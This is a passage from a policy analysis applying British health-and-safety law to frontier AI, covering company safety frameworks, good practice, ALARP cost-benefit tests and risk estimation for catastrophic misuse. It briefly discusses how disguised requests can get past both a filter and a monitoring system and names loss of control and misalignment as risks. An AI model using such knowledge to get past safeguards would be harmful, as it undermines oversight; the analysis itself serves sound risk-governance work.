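The companies agree less than the table suggests, because those that share an element often mean different things by it. Most of the companies with capability thresholds have one for biological weapons, but they measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI asks whether the model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with the harm expected in a world without generative AI. Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" an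 attack.

Suppose a rival has already released a model that gives novices dangerous help, and a new model gives just as much. Measured against a 2021 baseline, the new model clearly exceeds the threshold. Under Meta's wording, the company could argue that the model enables nothing unique. If a regulator recognised "having a biological threshold" as good practice, Meta and a company using the 2021 baseline would both comply, yet one might release a model that the other would hold back.

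The policies don't all address the same dangers either. Meta's covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Cohere's concentrates on risks such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Naver and xAI list loss of control as a risk, and Google DeepMind has thresholds for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Industry practice on loss of control therefore hardly exists yet.

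The pattern also conflicts with the regulators' order of preference. All twelve policies contain deployment safeguards, which manage an existing hazard, but only eight contain conditions for halting development, which could prevent the hazard from arising. This is unsurprising, because a filter costs a developer much less than cancelling a model. An auditor who copied the most common practices would therefore favour measures that regulators rank lower.

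METR counted whether a policy contains an element, not whether the company follows it or whether it works. The SaferAI study scored the content of twelve frameworks and found much weaker commitments. The counts also go out of date quickly. METR's count of conditions for halting development includes Anthropic, which dropped its unilateral commitment to pause about two months later.

### Technical standards

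HSE accepts standards from bodies such as the British Standards Institution and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) as sources of good practice, and these would normally be better sources than company policies. The best-known AI standard, *ISO/IEC 42001* (2023), describes how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and review its own work. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing others for the AI Act, mainly for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

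Neither a management standard nor the European standards would help much with the untested filter. Meeting a management standard can show that a company has a process for deciding how long to test, but that process could produce almost any answer. The standard could still count as good practice for governance. The European standards deal mostly with a different problem. A system could sort job applications fairly and still run on a model that can help make a weapon.

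The EU's Code of Practice comes closer. A British regulator could recognise its requirement for measurable risk tiers, and under section 16 HSE could even approve that part of the Code on its own. But because each company sets its own tiers, recognition would not settle how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

The most useful standard for an auditor would probably be a test method that specifies how many people attack a filter, what skills and tools they have, how long they work and what counts as getting through. Companies could agree on a method more easily than on a pass mark, since a method doesn't commit them to accepting any particular level of risk. Without a common method, a claim that a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests means little, because the figure depends on which requests the company tried.

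### When companies write the standard

If AI developers wrote the good practice by which regulators judge them, they would be following a precedent from the nuclear industry. Every company that holds a nuclear site licence in Britain belongs to the Safety Directors' Forum (2025), whose working groups write good practice guides that the industry then adopts. This is sensible because the operators know the most about their plants.

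The arrangement works partly because a regulator oversees it. Where industry guidance differs from ONR's view of good practice, ONR tries to reconcile the two and, where possible, records the difference in its own guidance. Nuclear operators also have less reason to race each other than AI developers do. AI developers would write their guides under heavy commercial pressure, and no British regulator yet has the authority to tell them that a guide is too weak.

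Five developers might test their filters for two, four, eight, ten and twelve weeks. If good practice means what every company does, the standard is two weeks, and the company that tests for twelve has no legal reason to continue. A guide that needs unanimous agreement will tend to produce the same result. If good practice instead means the most that any company does, the standard is twelve weeks. The other four must catch up whether or not the extra time achieves anything, and no company will want to be the first to try sixteen. The company with the longest tests might even extend them to burden its rivals.

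British regulators avoid both outcomes by judging the practice on its merits instead of counting the companies that follow it. HSE might decide that eight weeks is good enough, which would raise the standard for two companies and leave the other three free to do more. The company that tests for twelve weeks would still influence the standard by showing that longer testing is possible and how much it costs. HSE accepts that good practice can change when better or cheaper controls appear, when people learn more about the hazard, or when they no longer accept the existing level of protection. The standard can therefore rise towards the best company's practice, after a delay while the regulator checks that the improvement is worth having.

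The delay can be long. In Baker v Quantum, ordinary employers could still rely on the 1972 noise limit well into the 1980s. HSE doesn't let companies with major hazards rely on good practice alone if it doesn't fully cover their circumstances, and expects them to look for further measures. When the consequences could be severe, HSE also gives more weight to sound engineering than to arguments that failure is improbable.

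HSE's major hazards staff add that most guidance for onshore industries "does not adequately deal with risks to the public". AI guidance could easily have a similar gap, because developers have stronger reasons to agree on how to protect their customers and trade secrets than on how to protect people who will never use their products.

### Whether practice can settle while models keep changing

Nuclear practice changes slowly. ONR counts its own Safety Assessment Principles as good practice, and the edition it is now replacing dates from 2014. Twelve years between editions would be far too long for AI, where the first company safety policy appeared only in September 2023.

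Some practices can outlast the models they apply to, while others may soon go out of date. A rule that no single employee may copy a model's weights made sense in 2023 and still does. A list of test questions about pathogens may be useless within a year, because every new model answers them all or because developers have trained on them. The regulator could put lasting rules in an approved code and details that date quickly in ordinary guidance. Each revision of an approved code needs consultation and a minister's consent, whereas guidance is quicker to change but carries less weight in court.

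A third route is section 15 of the 1974 Act, which lets health and safety regulations refer to a document "as revised or re-issued from time to time". A regulation could therefore require developers to use the latest version of a published test method. Whoever revised the method would then be changing the law without going back to Parliament, so a public body should control the document, even if developers do most of the drafting.

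ONR allows the builder of a series of identical reactors to use the last plant as a template for the next, without re-examining every argument, if the overall risks are low and the builder takes account of anything learned since. A developer could reasonably reuse evidence in this way for a minor update to a model, but not for a much more capable model, even one with a nearly identical design, because the danger depends on what the model can do. The developer should stop relying on the earlier evidence once test results go beyond the range it covered.

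For older products, HSE expects a company to compare its existing controls with current good practice and to upgrade them where that is reasonably practicable. Upgrading an old chemical plant can mean rebuilding it, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can often replace a filter in a day, so it would have much less excuse for keeping an outdated one.

Lack of experience with AI safeguards is a bigger obstacle to this test than the pace of change. In most industries, a practice becomes established through years of use, including accidents that expose its faults. No catastrophe has tested any of the AI safeguards in METR's survey. Widespread use of a filter shows that companies can afford it and customers will accept it, but is very little evidence that it would stop a determined attacker. Deliberate testing of AI safeguards has to provide much of the evidence that other industries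 got from accidents.

### Criteria for admitting a practice

HSE has its own tests for recognising good practice. The practice must take account of the risks to individuals and society, the sacrifice involved, and the feasibility and effectiveness of the controls. It must favour removing hazards over managing them, have a clear scope and be something that people can specify clearly. Adapted to AI, those tests suggest that a regulator should admit a practice to its list only if it meets seven conditions:

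1. **Scope.** The description names the danger, the kinds of model and release it covers, and the level of capability beyond which it no longer applies.
2. **Precision.** Two auditors with the same records would agree on whether a company had followed it. "Appropriate testing" would fail.
3. **Evidence.** People independent of the developer have tested the practice, including by trying to defeat it, and found that it materially reduces the risk.
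4. **Feasibility.** At least one developer has used it on a comparable model, so its cost and side effects are known. Most developers need not have adopted it, because that would give the slowest a veto.
5. **Order of preference.** The regulator has considered whether removing or reducing the hazard would be reasonably practicable instead.
6. **Independence.** Developers may draft the practice, but the regulator decides, after consulting people outside the industry, and publishes its reasons.
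7. **Expiry.** Recognition ends on a fixed date, or sooner if somebody shows a reliable way round the practice, unless the regulator renews it.

The fourth and seventh conditions go furthest beyond HSE's text. The fourth makes it possible to recognise a good practice early, which matters when a model may be obsolete before most companies have copied its safeguards. However, one company's experience may not transfer to another, so the regulator should be more sceptical of evidence that only one developer has produced. The seventh makes a neglected list shrink over time rather than keep protecting companies that follow outdated advice.

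A rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights would probably meet all seven once a regulator had considered it. Most current conditions for halting development would fail because they are imprecise. A rule requiring eight weeks of attacks on a filter by outside testers is harder to judge. If the testers are still finding new ways through in the eighth week, duration is the wrong thing to measure, and a better rule would require testing to continue until they had gone, say, three weeks without finding another. A developer that wanted to release sooner would then have to show that it had an equally effective alternative.

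## Weighing the cost of a safeguard against the risk it removes

If no recognised good practice covers a hazard, the dutyholder has to compare the cost of each further safeguard with the harm it would prevent. A rough comparison is enough for many decisions, but a full cost-benefit analysis, which expresses both sides in pounds, may help for major hazards. An auditor can easily repeat the arithmetic. Disputes are mostly about its inputs, and frontier AI adds some new ones.

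### The calculation

The method has six steps:

1. List the safeguards that could reduce the risk further.
2. Estimate how much each one would reduce the yearly frequency of the accident.
3. Put a value on the deaths and injuries this would prevent in an average year.
4. Add up that value over the life of the safeguard, giving less weight to later years.
5. Multiply the total by the disproportion factor.
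6. Compare the result with the cost of the safeguard, and adopt the safeguard unless the cost is higher.

In symbols, the company may refuse a safeguard only if

C > D × B, where B = f × A × (n₁v₁ + n₂v₂ + n₃v₃)

HSE gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people. The example appears in the *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views that the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA) keeps on its website. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* still lists a checklist of the same name.

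| Symbol | Meaning | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| C | Cost of the safeguard to the company, less any savings | To be compared with the result |
| D | Disproportion factor | 10 |
| B | Value of the harm prevented | £8,200 |
| f | Reduction in the yearly frequency of the accident | 1 in 100,000 (the safeguard removes the whole risk) |
| A | Years of benefit, after any discounting | 25, without discounting |
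| n₁, n₂, n₃ | Number of deaths, major injuries and minor injuries | 20, 40 and 200 |
| v₁, v₂, v₃ | Value of preventing one of each | £1.25 million, £140,000 and £11,000 |

One explosion would cause £32.8 million of harm. At an annual chance of 1 in 100,000, that comes to £328 a year, or £8,200 over the plant's 25-year life. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £82,000 to eliminate the risk. The explosion has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening during the plant's life, which is why the sum may seem very small for 20 lives.

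The example leaves out discounting, which gives less weight to later costs and benefits. In its principles for cost-benefit analysis, HSE discounts costs at the Treasury's rate of 3.5% a year. It discounts safety benefits at an effective rate of only 1.5%, because it assumes that the value people place on safety rises by about 2% a year as they grow richer.

The gap between the two rates can reverse a decision. Suppose a safeguard at the plant costs £4,000 a year for 25 years. Without discounting, it costs £100,000, above the £82,000 ceiling, so the company could refuse it. With discounting, the cost falls to about £66,000 and the ceiling to about £68,000, so the company would have to adopt it. Under the draft checklist, a company that rejects a safeguard with large future costs should therefore show that discounting would not change the decision.

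Discounting will matter less for AI, since a model may be on sale for only a year or two. But a short life also shrinks a safeguard's benefit, and a developer could exploit this by counting only the benefit to the first model that uses it. If the developer will reuse a filter in its next three models, it should count the benefit across all four. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot assume a short life, because copies may stay in use indefinitely.

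Companies also have to test how much the answer depends on their assumptions. The draft checklist says some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the explosion could be three times as frequent as the company estimated, the ceiling would be £246,000, so the company would have a weak case for refusing a £150,000 safeguard.

### What preventing a death is worth

The value of preventing a fatality is the sum that British public bodies assign to a risk reduction expected to save one life. They base it on what people will pay for small improvements in their own safety, not on the price of a particular person's life. If each of 10,000 people would pay £170 to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay £1.7 million to prevent one expected death.

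HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of that, £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial, such as lost output. At this value, the deaths in the chemical plant example would account for £11,320 of the benefit instead of £6,250.

HSE's earlier benchmark was about £1 million in 2001, taken from the figure the transport department used to appraise new road schemes. The pipeline industry still works from that number. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) adjusts it for retail price inflation to about £2.5 million and treats the result as a minimum.

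The difference between £2.3 million and £2.5 million will rarely change a decision. Which country's figure is used matters more, because the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, roughly four times HSE's. An American developer under a British duty shouldn't be free to pick the lower figure. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* argues that wider use of evidence-based values would make decisions more consistent. An AI regulator could get much of that consistency by publishing one figure and requiring every developer to use it.

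### How much disproportion is gross

The usual disproportion factors come from HSE's evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry in the 1980s. According to ONR, John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, about two where the risk was low and about ten where it was high. HSE gives the same figures as its nuclear inspectors' starting point and says its major hazards staff use similar rules of thumb.

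These numbers therefore have a regulator's authority but not a court's. Later guidance stays fairly close to Locke. UKOPA recommends a factor of 10 to pipeline operators that have not set their own, and according to slides from one of its meetings (UKOPA, 2006), the factor is "rarely" above about 30. The factor can't be below one, because the company would then be valuing safety at less than the standard rate.

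UKOPA's guide does the comparison in a different order, which some auditors may find easier. It divides the yearly cost of a safeguard by the number of deaths it prevents per year, then divides the result by the value of preventing a fatality. The £4,000-a-year safeguard at the chemical plant would prevent 0.0002 deaths a year, so it costs £20 million per death prevented. Dividing by £2.5 million gives 8, which is below UKOPA's limit of 10, so the operator should adopt it.

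For catastrophic AI risk, a disproportion factor of ten is the natural starting point. HSE takes account of how severe an accident would be as well as each person's chance of dying, and it used ten for the chemical plant although the explosion was very unlikely. A developer that argues for two because any one person's chance of dying is low is leaving out severity. The regulator should fix the factor in advance, because a developer that can choose between two and ten after seeing the costs can change the most it must spend on a safeguard fivefold.

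### Which costs count

A company may count what it spends on installing and running a safeguard, including training and extra maintenance. It may also count lost profit if it has to shut the plant solely to fit the safeguard, and any continuing loss if the plant then runs more slowly. It must subtract whatever the safeguard saves. The draft checklist rules out "gold plating", so a company can't price a needlessly expensive version of a safeguard to justify rejecting it.

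How a company counts savings can decide whether it must adopt a safeguard. Suppose a safeguard at the chemical plant costs £120,000 and is expected to prevent £20,000 of damage to the company's equipment. If the company subtracts this saving from the cost, the net cost is £100,000, which is above the £82,000 ceiling, so it may refuse the safeguard. If it adds the saving to the safety benefits instead, the factor of 10 applies to the saving too, the ceiling rises to £282,000, and the company must adopt the safeguard. HSE's convention is to subtract the saving, but it notes that some companies add it to the benefits, which favours safety.

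Lost production gets close attention because it can easily exceed every other cost. If a power station was going to close for maintenance anyway, ONR lets the operator count only the extra days of closure. The draft checklist also separates lost production from deferred production. Oil that stays in the ground while engineers work on a platform is still there afterwards, so the operator may count interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs, but not the value of the oil.

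On the benefit side, the company has to count every reduction in risk to workers, the public and the wider community. It can also include avoided evacuations and clean-up. If a safeguard against one kind of accident also helps with another, both benefits count. For example, a filter built to stop questions about biological weapons might also block some about nerve agents, and a developer should count that benefit too.

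The company's ability to pay is irrelevant. If it mattered, people living near a struggling chemical works would be entitled to less protection than people living near a profitable one, and a company could reduce its obligations by keeping itself short of money. An AI start-up that can't afford to test its filter properly has not shown that testing is unreasonable, and may have to release a less capable model or no model at all.

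ONR allows some room for practical limits, which can count as time or trouble. This could matter in AI because few people are qualified to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. If a developer has only six such specialists and they are already working on a more serious problem, moving them would increase the risk from that problem. The developer could reasonably explain its order of priorities, and an auditor could reasonably ask why it hadn't hired more specialists.

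### Whether delay is a cost

A developer can count delay as a cost, since the 1949 judgment in Edwards named time as well as money. The amount depends on whether the delay loses income or only defers it. Suppose a new model would earn £100 million a month in extra profit for a year, until its successor replaced it. If three months of testing delay the launch but not the successor, the developer loses £300 million. If the successor is delayed by the same amount, the developer gets the same £1.2 billion three months later, which costs only about £10 million at a discount rate of 3.5% a year.

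An auditor could check the claimed cost of delaying a release for testing against the company's internal launch plans. The plans should also show whether testers could have started earlier, while other teams were still preparing the release, since HSE expects a company to consider whether rescheduling would change the balance between cost and risk. If the company counts lost profit as a cost, it must count only the extra profit the new model would have earned, because some customers will keep paying for the old model during the delay.

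### Whether lost public benefits count

Delay also harms people other than the developer. If a model would speed up the discovery of a drug, some patients may die because the drug arrived three months late. Under present guidance, the developer can't count those deaths against the safeguard. The draft checklist limits costs to those the dutyholder incurs, and ONR excludes sacrifices outside the dutyholder's business. ONR also says it has no authority to judge national considerations such as decarbonisation or "keeping the lights on".

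This is lopsided, because a company must count safety benefits to everybody but costs only to itself. A partial defence is that customers pay for much of the good a model does them, so the developer's lost profit already includes some of that good. It won't include all of it, though, especially when a medical discovery benefits people who never bought anything from the developer.

The missing benefits could be large. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs science's gains in income and health against the danger that it makes biological catastrophes easier to cause. The two would cancel out only if such catastrophes killed, on average, about 0.16% of humanity every year, which is about four times the rate the paper derives from specialists' forecasts. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) summarises a similar result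 for AI that the economist Charles Jones reached in 2024. If AI also reduces mortality, it can be worth accepting a relatively large one-time risk of killing everyone in return for growth of 10% a year.

Both results concern whether to have the technology at all, so they are of little help in judging a safeguard that takes three months. The public loses three months of benefits from such a delay. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds two things to Jones's 2024 model, the option of pausing deployment to work on safety and growth from sources other than AI, and shows that they weaken the case for accepting high risk.

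Public benefits are probably best weighed in the rules rather than in each developer's calculation. Ministers could give models for medical research a faster route, publish their reasons and answer for them. The taskforce's proposed factor about preventing desirable activities would instead let each company make the argument for itself. If Parliament allowed that, it should at least require developers to count benefits as delayed rather than lost, and to support them with the same quality of evidence as the risks.

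### Losing ground to a less careful rival

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, arguing that less careful developers would set the pace if it stopped. For a cost-benefit analysis, this argument contains two claims that need different treatment. The first is that the developer would lose customers, and the second is that the world would become more dangerous because a less careful company would win them.

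Business lost because a safeguard causes delay is a cost to the dutyholder, who can count it if there is evidence for it. Under a general duty, this loss would be smaller than it is now, because only rivals that the law does not cover could gain from the delay.

The claim about danger has some support in British practice. ONR expects a dutyholder to consider whether a safeguard creates new risks, and the Irish energy regulator's guidance, which UKOPA quotes, is similar. For example, a chemical works that stores less on site may need more deliveries by road tanker, and it would be foolish to ignore the extra crashes. The same reasoning suggests that a developer should not ignore the extra risk from a rival.

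A tanker crash follows fairly predictably from the company's own choice, whereas a rival decides for itself how careful to be and may be under the same duty. ONR's guidance excludes risks from outside the business unless the dutyholder can do something to reduce them.

Allowing the claim would also make the duty ineffective. Suppose five developers each have a safeguard that would prevent ten expected deaths a year, but each believes that stopping to install it would push customers towards worse companies and cause twelve deaths. All five refuse, and fifty people a year die who would have lived if the developers had all installed their safeguards together. Each developer's arithmetic is correct, so an auditor checking them one at a time would have to pass them all.

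Another reason for distrust is the "winner's curse" in AI, which Shulman and Thornley describe in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*. Other things being equal, the developers most likely to deploy a dangerous system are the ones that most underestimate the danger. Those developers will also find it easiest to believe that they are more careful than others.

The claim could still be true in a particular case. A careful developer bound by British law might lose its lead to a reckless one abroad, and the duty would then have made everybody less safe. When ONR decides what to do about a site, it can take account of risks beyond the dutyholder's own business, even though the dutyholder can't use them to show that it has met its duty. An AI regulator could likewise find that a developer had left out a reasonably practicable safeguard, but allow the release anyway because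 of a specific foreign competitor. It could publish that reasoning, and the standard would stay the same for the next developer.

### Multiplying by millions of deaths

HSE's method multiplies the value of preventing one death by the number of deaths, and the same calculation can be done for more than 20 deaths. But the value comes from studies of small risks to individuals, often around 1 in 10,000, so it may not hold for a disaster that kills millions.

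The value holds better than one might expect, because each person cares about their own chance of dying. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing one person in a hundred, each person's risk would be 1 in 100,000 a year, which is an ordinary figure for these studies. The value becomes doubtful when the risk to each individual is large, because few people could pay a hundred times as much to avoid a 1 in 100 chance of death as to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance.

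The sum also treats a million deaths in one disaster as equal to a million separate accidents, although a disaster on that scale would destroy hospitals, governments and families together. Raising the value per death is one way to allow for this. The draft checklist doubled it for cancer, and Shulman and Thornley suggest that deaths in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic should also be given a higher value than road deaths. But the disproportion factor already rises with severity, so a regulator that raised both would risk counting the same concern twice.

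Shulman and Thornley applied the standard American method to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They considered a set of government measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters:

1. The measures would cost less than $400 billion over ten years.
2. They would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
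3. Each American's chance of dying would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 American lives on average.
4. At $7 million a life, the low end of the transport department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost.

They chose several of these inputs to make the test harder to pass. With the main figure of $11.8 million a life, a discount rate of 3% and their own best guess of a 0.5-point reduction in risk, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

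The weak point is step 2. Shulman and Thornley defend the 0.1-percentage-point reduction by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds like ours and agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. That may well be right, but it is a judgment rather than a measurement. If the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, the cautious version of the calculation would fail. We can also infer little about AI alone from the result, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in spending they itemise.

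Jones's 2025 paper is specifically about AI. He starts from a value of $10 million a life, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly output per person. Covid-19 is his comparison: the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. (He concedes that there is little sense that this was the right amount.)

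How much to spend then depends on how much spending reduces the risk. Under Jones's rule, the ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the product of three numbers: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, the size of the risk, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious figures, the ratio is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

Jones's full model allows for diminishing returns. In the main case, he assumes that there is a 1% risk of extinction, that half of it is avoidable, and that spending a year's output would remove half of the avoidable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations.

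In a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The same would be true in the main case if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending were a fifth as effective. Nobody has measured how much AI safety spending reduces the risk of extinction, so Jones's averages partly reflect the ranges of values he chose to sample.

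Both papers are about how much a country should spend, not whether one company may refuse one safeguard. Neither uses a disproportion factor, so a British-style duty would require more spending than they recommend at the same level of risk. Jones also points out that AI companies' actions have huge effects on people outside the companies. The duty would correct for this by making a developer value strangers' lives as highly as its employees'.

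The estimated benefit of a safeguard depends heavily on whose lives are counted. Shulman and Thornley's main calculation includes only Americans, about one in 25 of the people alive. A British regulator that counted only people in Britain would estimate a benefit more than a hundred times smaller than one that counted everybody. The wording of section 3 of the 1974 Act doesn't limit it to British citizens, but no court has considered victims on the other side of the world. A new duty should specify who counts, because testing can't settle that question.

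### Putting a price on extinction

At HSE's value, the deaths of all 8 billion people come to about £18 quadrillion. A safeguard that removed a one-in-a-billion yearly chance of extinction would be worth about £18 million a year, or £180 million with a factor of 10. These numbers are large but usable, and they don't make every safeguard compulsory, as treating extinction as an infinite harm would.

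HSE's method uses the same value for a life whatever the probability of losing it. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal article about attempts to stop a particle accelerator that might supposedly destroy the Earth, also argues that a life is not worth less because the chance of losing it is smaller. The article multiplies $5 million by the world's population and concludes that the calculation looks extremely unfavourable for such accelerators. Some people find this multiplication absurd and would use a lower value for very small probabilities, as the American judge Richard Posner did in his work on catastrophes, but the article rejects that approach.

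The more serious objection is that £18 quadrillion is too low. It covers only the people alive now and leaves out everyone who would have lived later, as well as the loss of everything humanity has built. When Jones adds a single future generation as large as the present one, valuing each new life at twice an average American's remaining years, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% of output to 29.5%. Adding every possible future generation would make the harm close to infinite again. Shulman and Thornley think governments can't use that argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk and voters would not accept them. They think governments should count mainly the living, and spend more on the distant future only as far as voters are willing to pay for it.

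That is a reasonable position for a legal duty, but it means that for extinction the calculation should be used only to show that a safeguard is required. If the deaths of living people alone justify a safeguard's cost, the developer has to adopt it, since anything left out of the calculation would only strengthen the case. If they don't, the developer has not yet shown that it may leave the safeguard out, because the calculation omits much of what would be lost. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, also about a particle collider, makes the related point that a cost-benefit argument might justify taking a risk but can never show that the risk is negligible.

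The probability affects the result far more than any of these choices about value. If the safeguard removed a one-in-a-million chance of extinction instead of one in a billion, it would be worth £18 billion a year before any disproportion factor. At one in a trillion, it would be worth £18,000. A developer could defend almost any decision by choosing among these three probabilities, and an auditor would have no accident record to prove the developer wrong.

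## Judging compliance when the probability is unknown

The cost test requires an estimate of how much a safeguard would reduce the chance of an accident, and there is no record of AI catastrophes on which to base one. British nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem, because the worst reactor accidents are too rare to give good statistics. They still apply the duty when nobody can measure a risk precisely, but they ask for different evidence.

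### How nuclear inspectors treat uncertainty

ONR tries to establish where an uncertainty comes from, how large it is, what could reduce it and how it might affect the decision. If research or better data would help, it expects the operator to consider getting them if that is reasonably practicable. For an AI developer, this makes testing worthwhile even when it improves nothing directly. Testing a biological-weapons filter with attacks for three more months might leave the filter unchanged, but the company would know much more about how well it works.

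Where uncertainty remains, ONR's standard approach is to have operators use conservative assumptions, which err on the side of safety. A developer might assume that attackers will have better tools than its own testers did, and that the model can do somewhat more than the tests showed. The less the developer knows, the further its cautious estimate has to be from its best guess, and the more the duty requires it to do.

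ONR also expects a safety case to use independent and diverse arguments, so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. The same applies to layers of protection. Suppose a filter and a monitoring system each miss 1 in 100 harmful requests. If they fail independently, 1 request in 10,000 gets past both. If the same ways of disguising a request work against both, the figure could be as high as 1 in 100. An auditor can check this by collecting requests that get past the filter and counting how many also get past the monitoring system.

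The example also shows why ONR, like HSE, wants companies to test their assumptions. ONR is particularly concerned about "cliff-edge effects", where a slightly different assumption makes the consequences far worse.

However, ONR warns that overly conservative assumptions about severe accidents can lead an operator to conclude, wrongly, that nothing more is worth doing. For example, a developer that assumed a determined attacker would always get past its filter could argue that further testing was pointless, because that assumption reduces the filter's estimated benefit to zero. An auditor should therefore ask for a pessimistic estimate of the danger and a realistic estimate of what each safeguard would achieve.

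ONR sometimes accepts an argument based on sound engineering without a numerical estimate of risk, but for large and complex hazards it also wants a probabilistic analysis. It expects that analysis to find weaknesses in the plant as well as show that the plant meets a target.

### How likely is likely enough

When the probability is unknown, an auditor can often still apply the cost test by working out how much a safeguard would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost, without estimating how much it reduces it.

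Suppose the danger is a biological attack that would kill 10,000 people. At HSE's value for preventing a death, and with a disproportion factor of 10, a safeguard certain to prevent the attack would justify spending about £226 billion. Dividing the cost of a delay by that sum gives the break-even point, which is the smallest reduction in the probability of the attack that would justify the delay.

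| Cost of three months' testing | The developer must test if this cuts the chance of the attack by at least |
|---|---|
| £10 million (income deferred) | 1 in 23,000 |
| £300 million (income lost) | 1 in 750 |

If credible estimates of the risk reduction range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the developer must do the testing if it costs £10 million and may refuse if it costs £300 million. Both answers hold across the whole range, so the experts don't have to agree on an estimate.

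The disagreement matters when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. Suppose the testing costs £300 million, one expert puts the reduction at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 200, which makes the testing compulsory, but their geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is 1 in 1,000, which does not. The ordinary average gives the correct expected number of deaths if each expert is equally likely to be right, but it also lets one alarmed expert decide the result. A regulator should choose the averaging rule before anybody sees the estimates. Section 40 of the 1974 Act puts the burden of proof on the company, which is a reason to resolve close cases in favour of the safeguard.

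Planners for climate change and natural disasters use a related technique called robust decision making, which tests each option against many plausible futures. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that the technique's suitability for frontier AI is largely untested and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to decisions with this much uncertainty. The break-even calculation avoids some of that difficulty, but only if the range of estimates honestly reflects the uncertainty.

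### Adapting the engineers' method

Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of rare accidents by breaking them into more common events. A fault tree traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. The analyst then combines the probabilities along the branches. American regulators first did this on a large scale in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

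The method assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that this doesn't hold for frontier AI, which has general abilities and works in open-ended settings. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts. The EU's Code of Practice tells companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling, but they report that there is no consensus on what that is. An auditor could therefore criticise a developer for having no method, but would struggle to show that its method was the wrong one.

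*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, tries to keep the nuclear method's systematic approach without the failure records. Assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace how each of these could lead to harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. They then place each risk in a band and record their assumptions and doubts in a workbook. Jackson and colleagues describe the result as a report card rather than a single probability.

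Bands reflect uncertainty better than precise figures, but they make the cost test less decisive. If a band covers a tenfold range of probability, the most a developer must spend on a safeguard also covers a tenfold range. The workbook helps an auditor mainly by showing where two assessors disagree. A regulator could test the method's reliability by having two teams assess the same model separately and comparing their bands.

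### Scenario models

A scenario model describes one route to harm in detail and puts numbers on it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models of cyberattacks, led by SaferAI. Each model multiplies four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first used case studies, data on real attacks and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then estimated how the factors would change for a given AI score on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, they used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws values at random from each estimate's range many times, to produce a range for the total damage.

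In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. It rose significantly again when the researchers assumed an AI that could reliably do every task in both sets. No single factor explained most of the increase. Because the factors are multiplied together, small increases in each can greatly increase the damage. If 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs £200,000, the yearly damage is £10 million. If AI raises all four factors by half, the damage is about £51 million.

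Multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. Suppose each of the four factors could be twice or half its estimate. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the result will usually be within a factor of four of the estimate. If the experts are too optimistic about all four factors, the true figure could be 16 times the estimate. An auditor should therefore check whether a simulation treats the errors as independent, because that assumption can make a very uncertain result look fairly precise.

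Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, so a developer could not yet justify a release with them. They publish the numbers so that other experts can identify where they disagree. Their models can draw on data about cybercrime because it happens every day, an advantage that models of AI catastrophes would lack. Murray and colleagues' models estimate economic damage, so a British-style duty would need a further step to estimate deaths.

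### Asking experts

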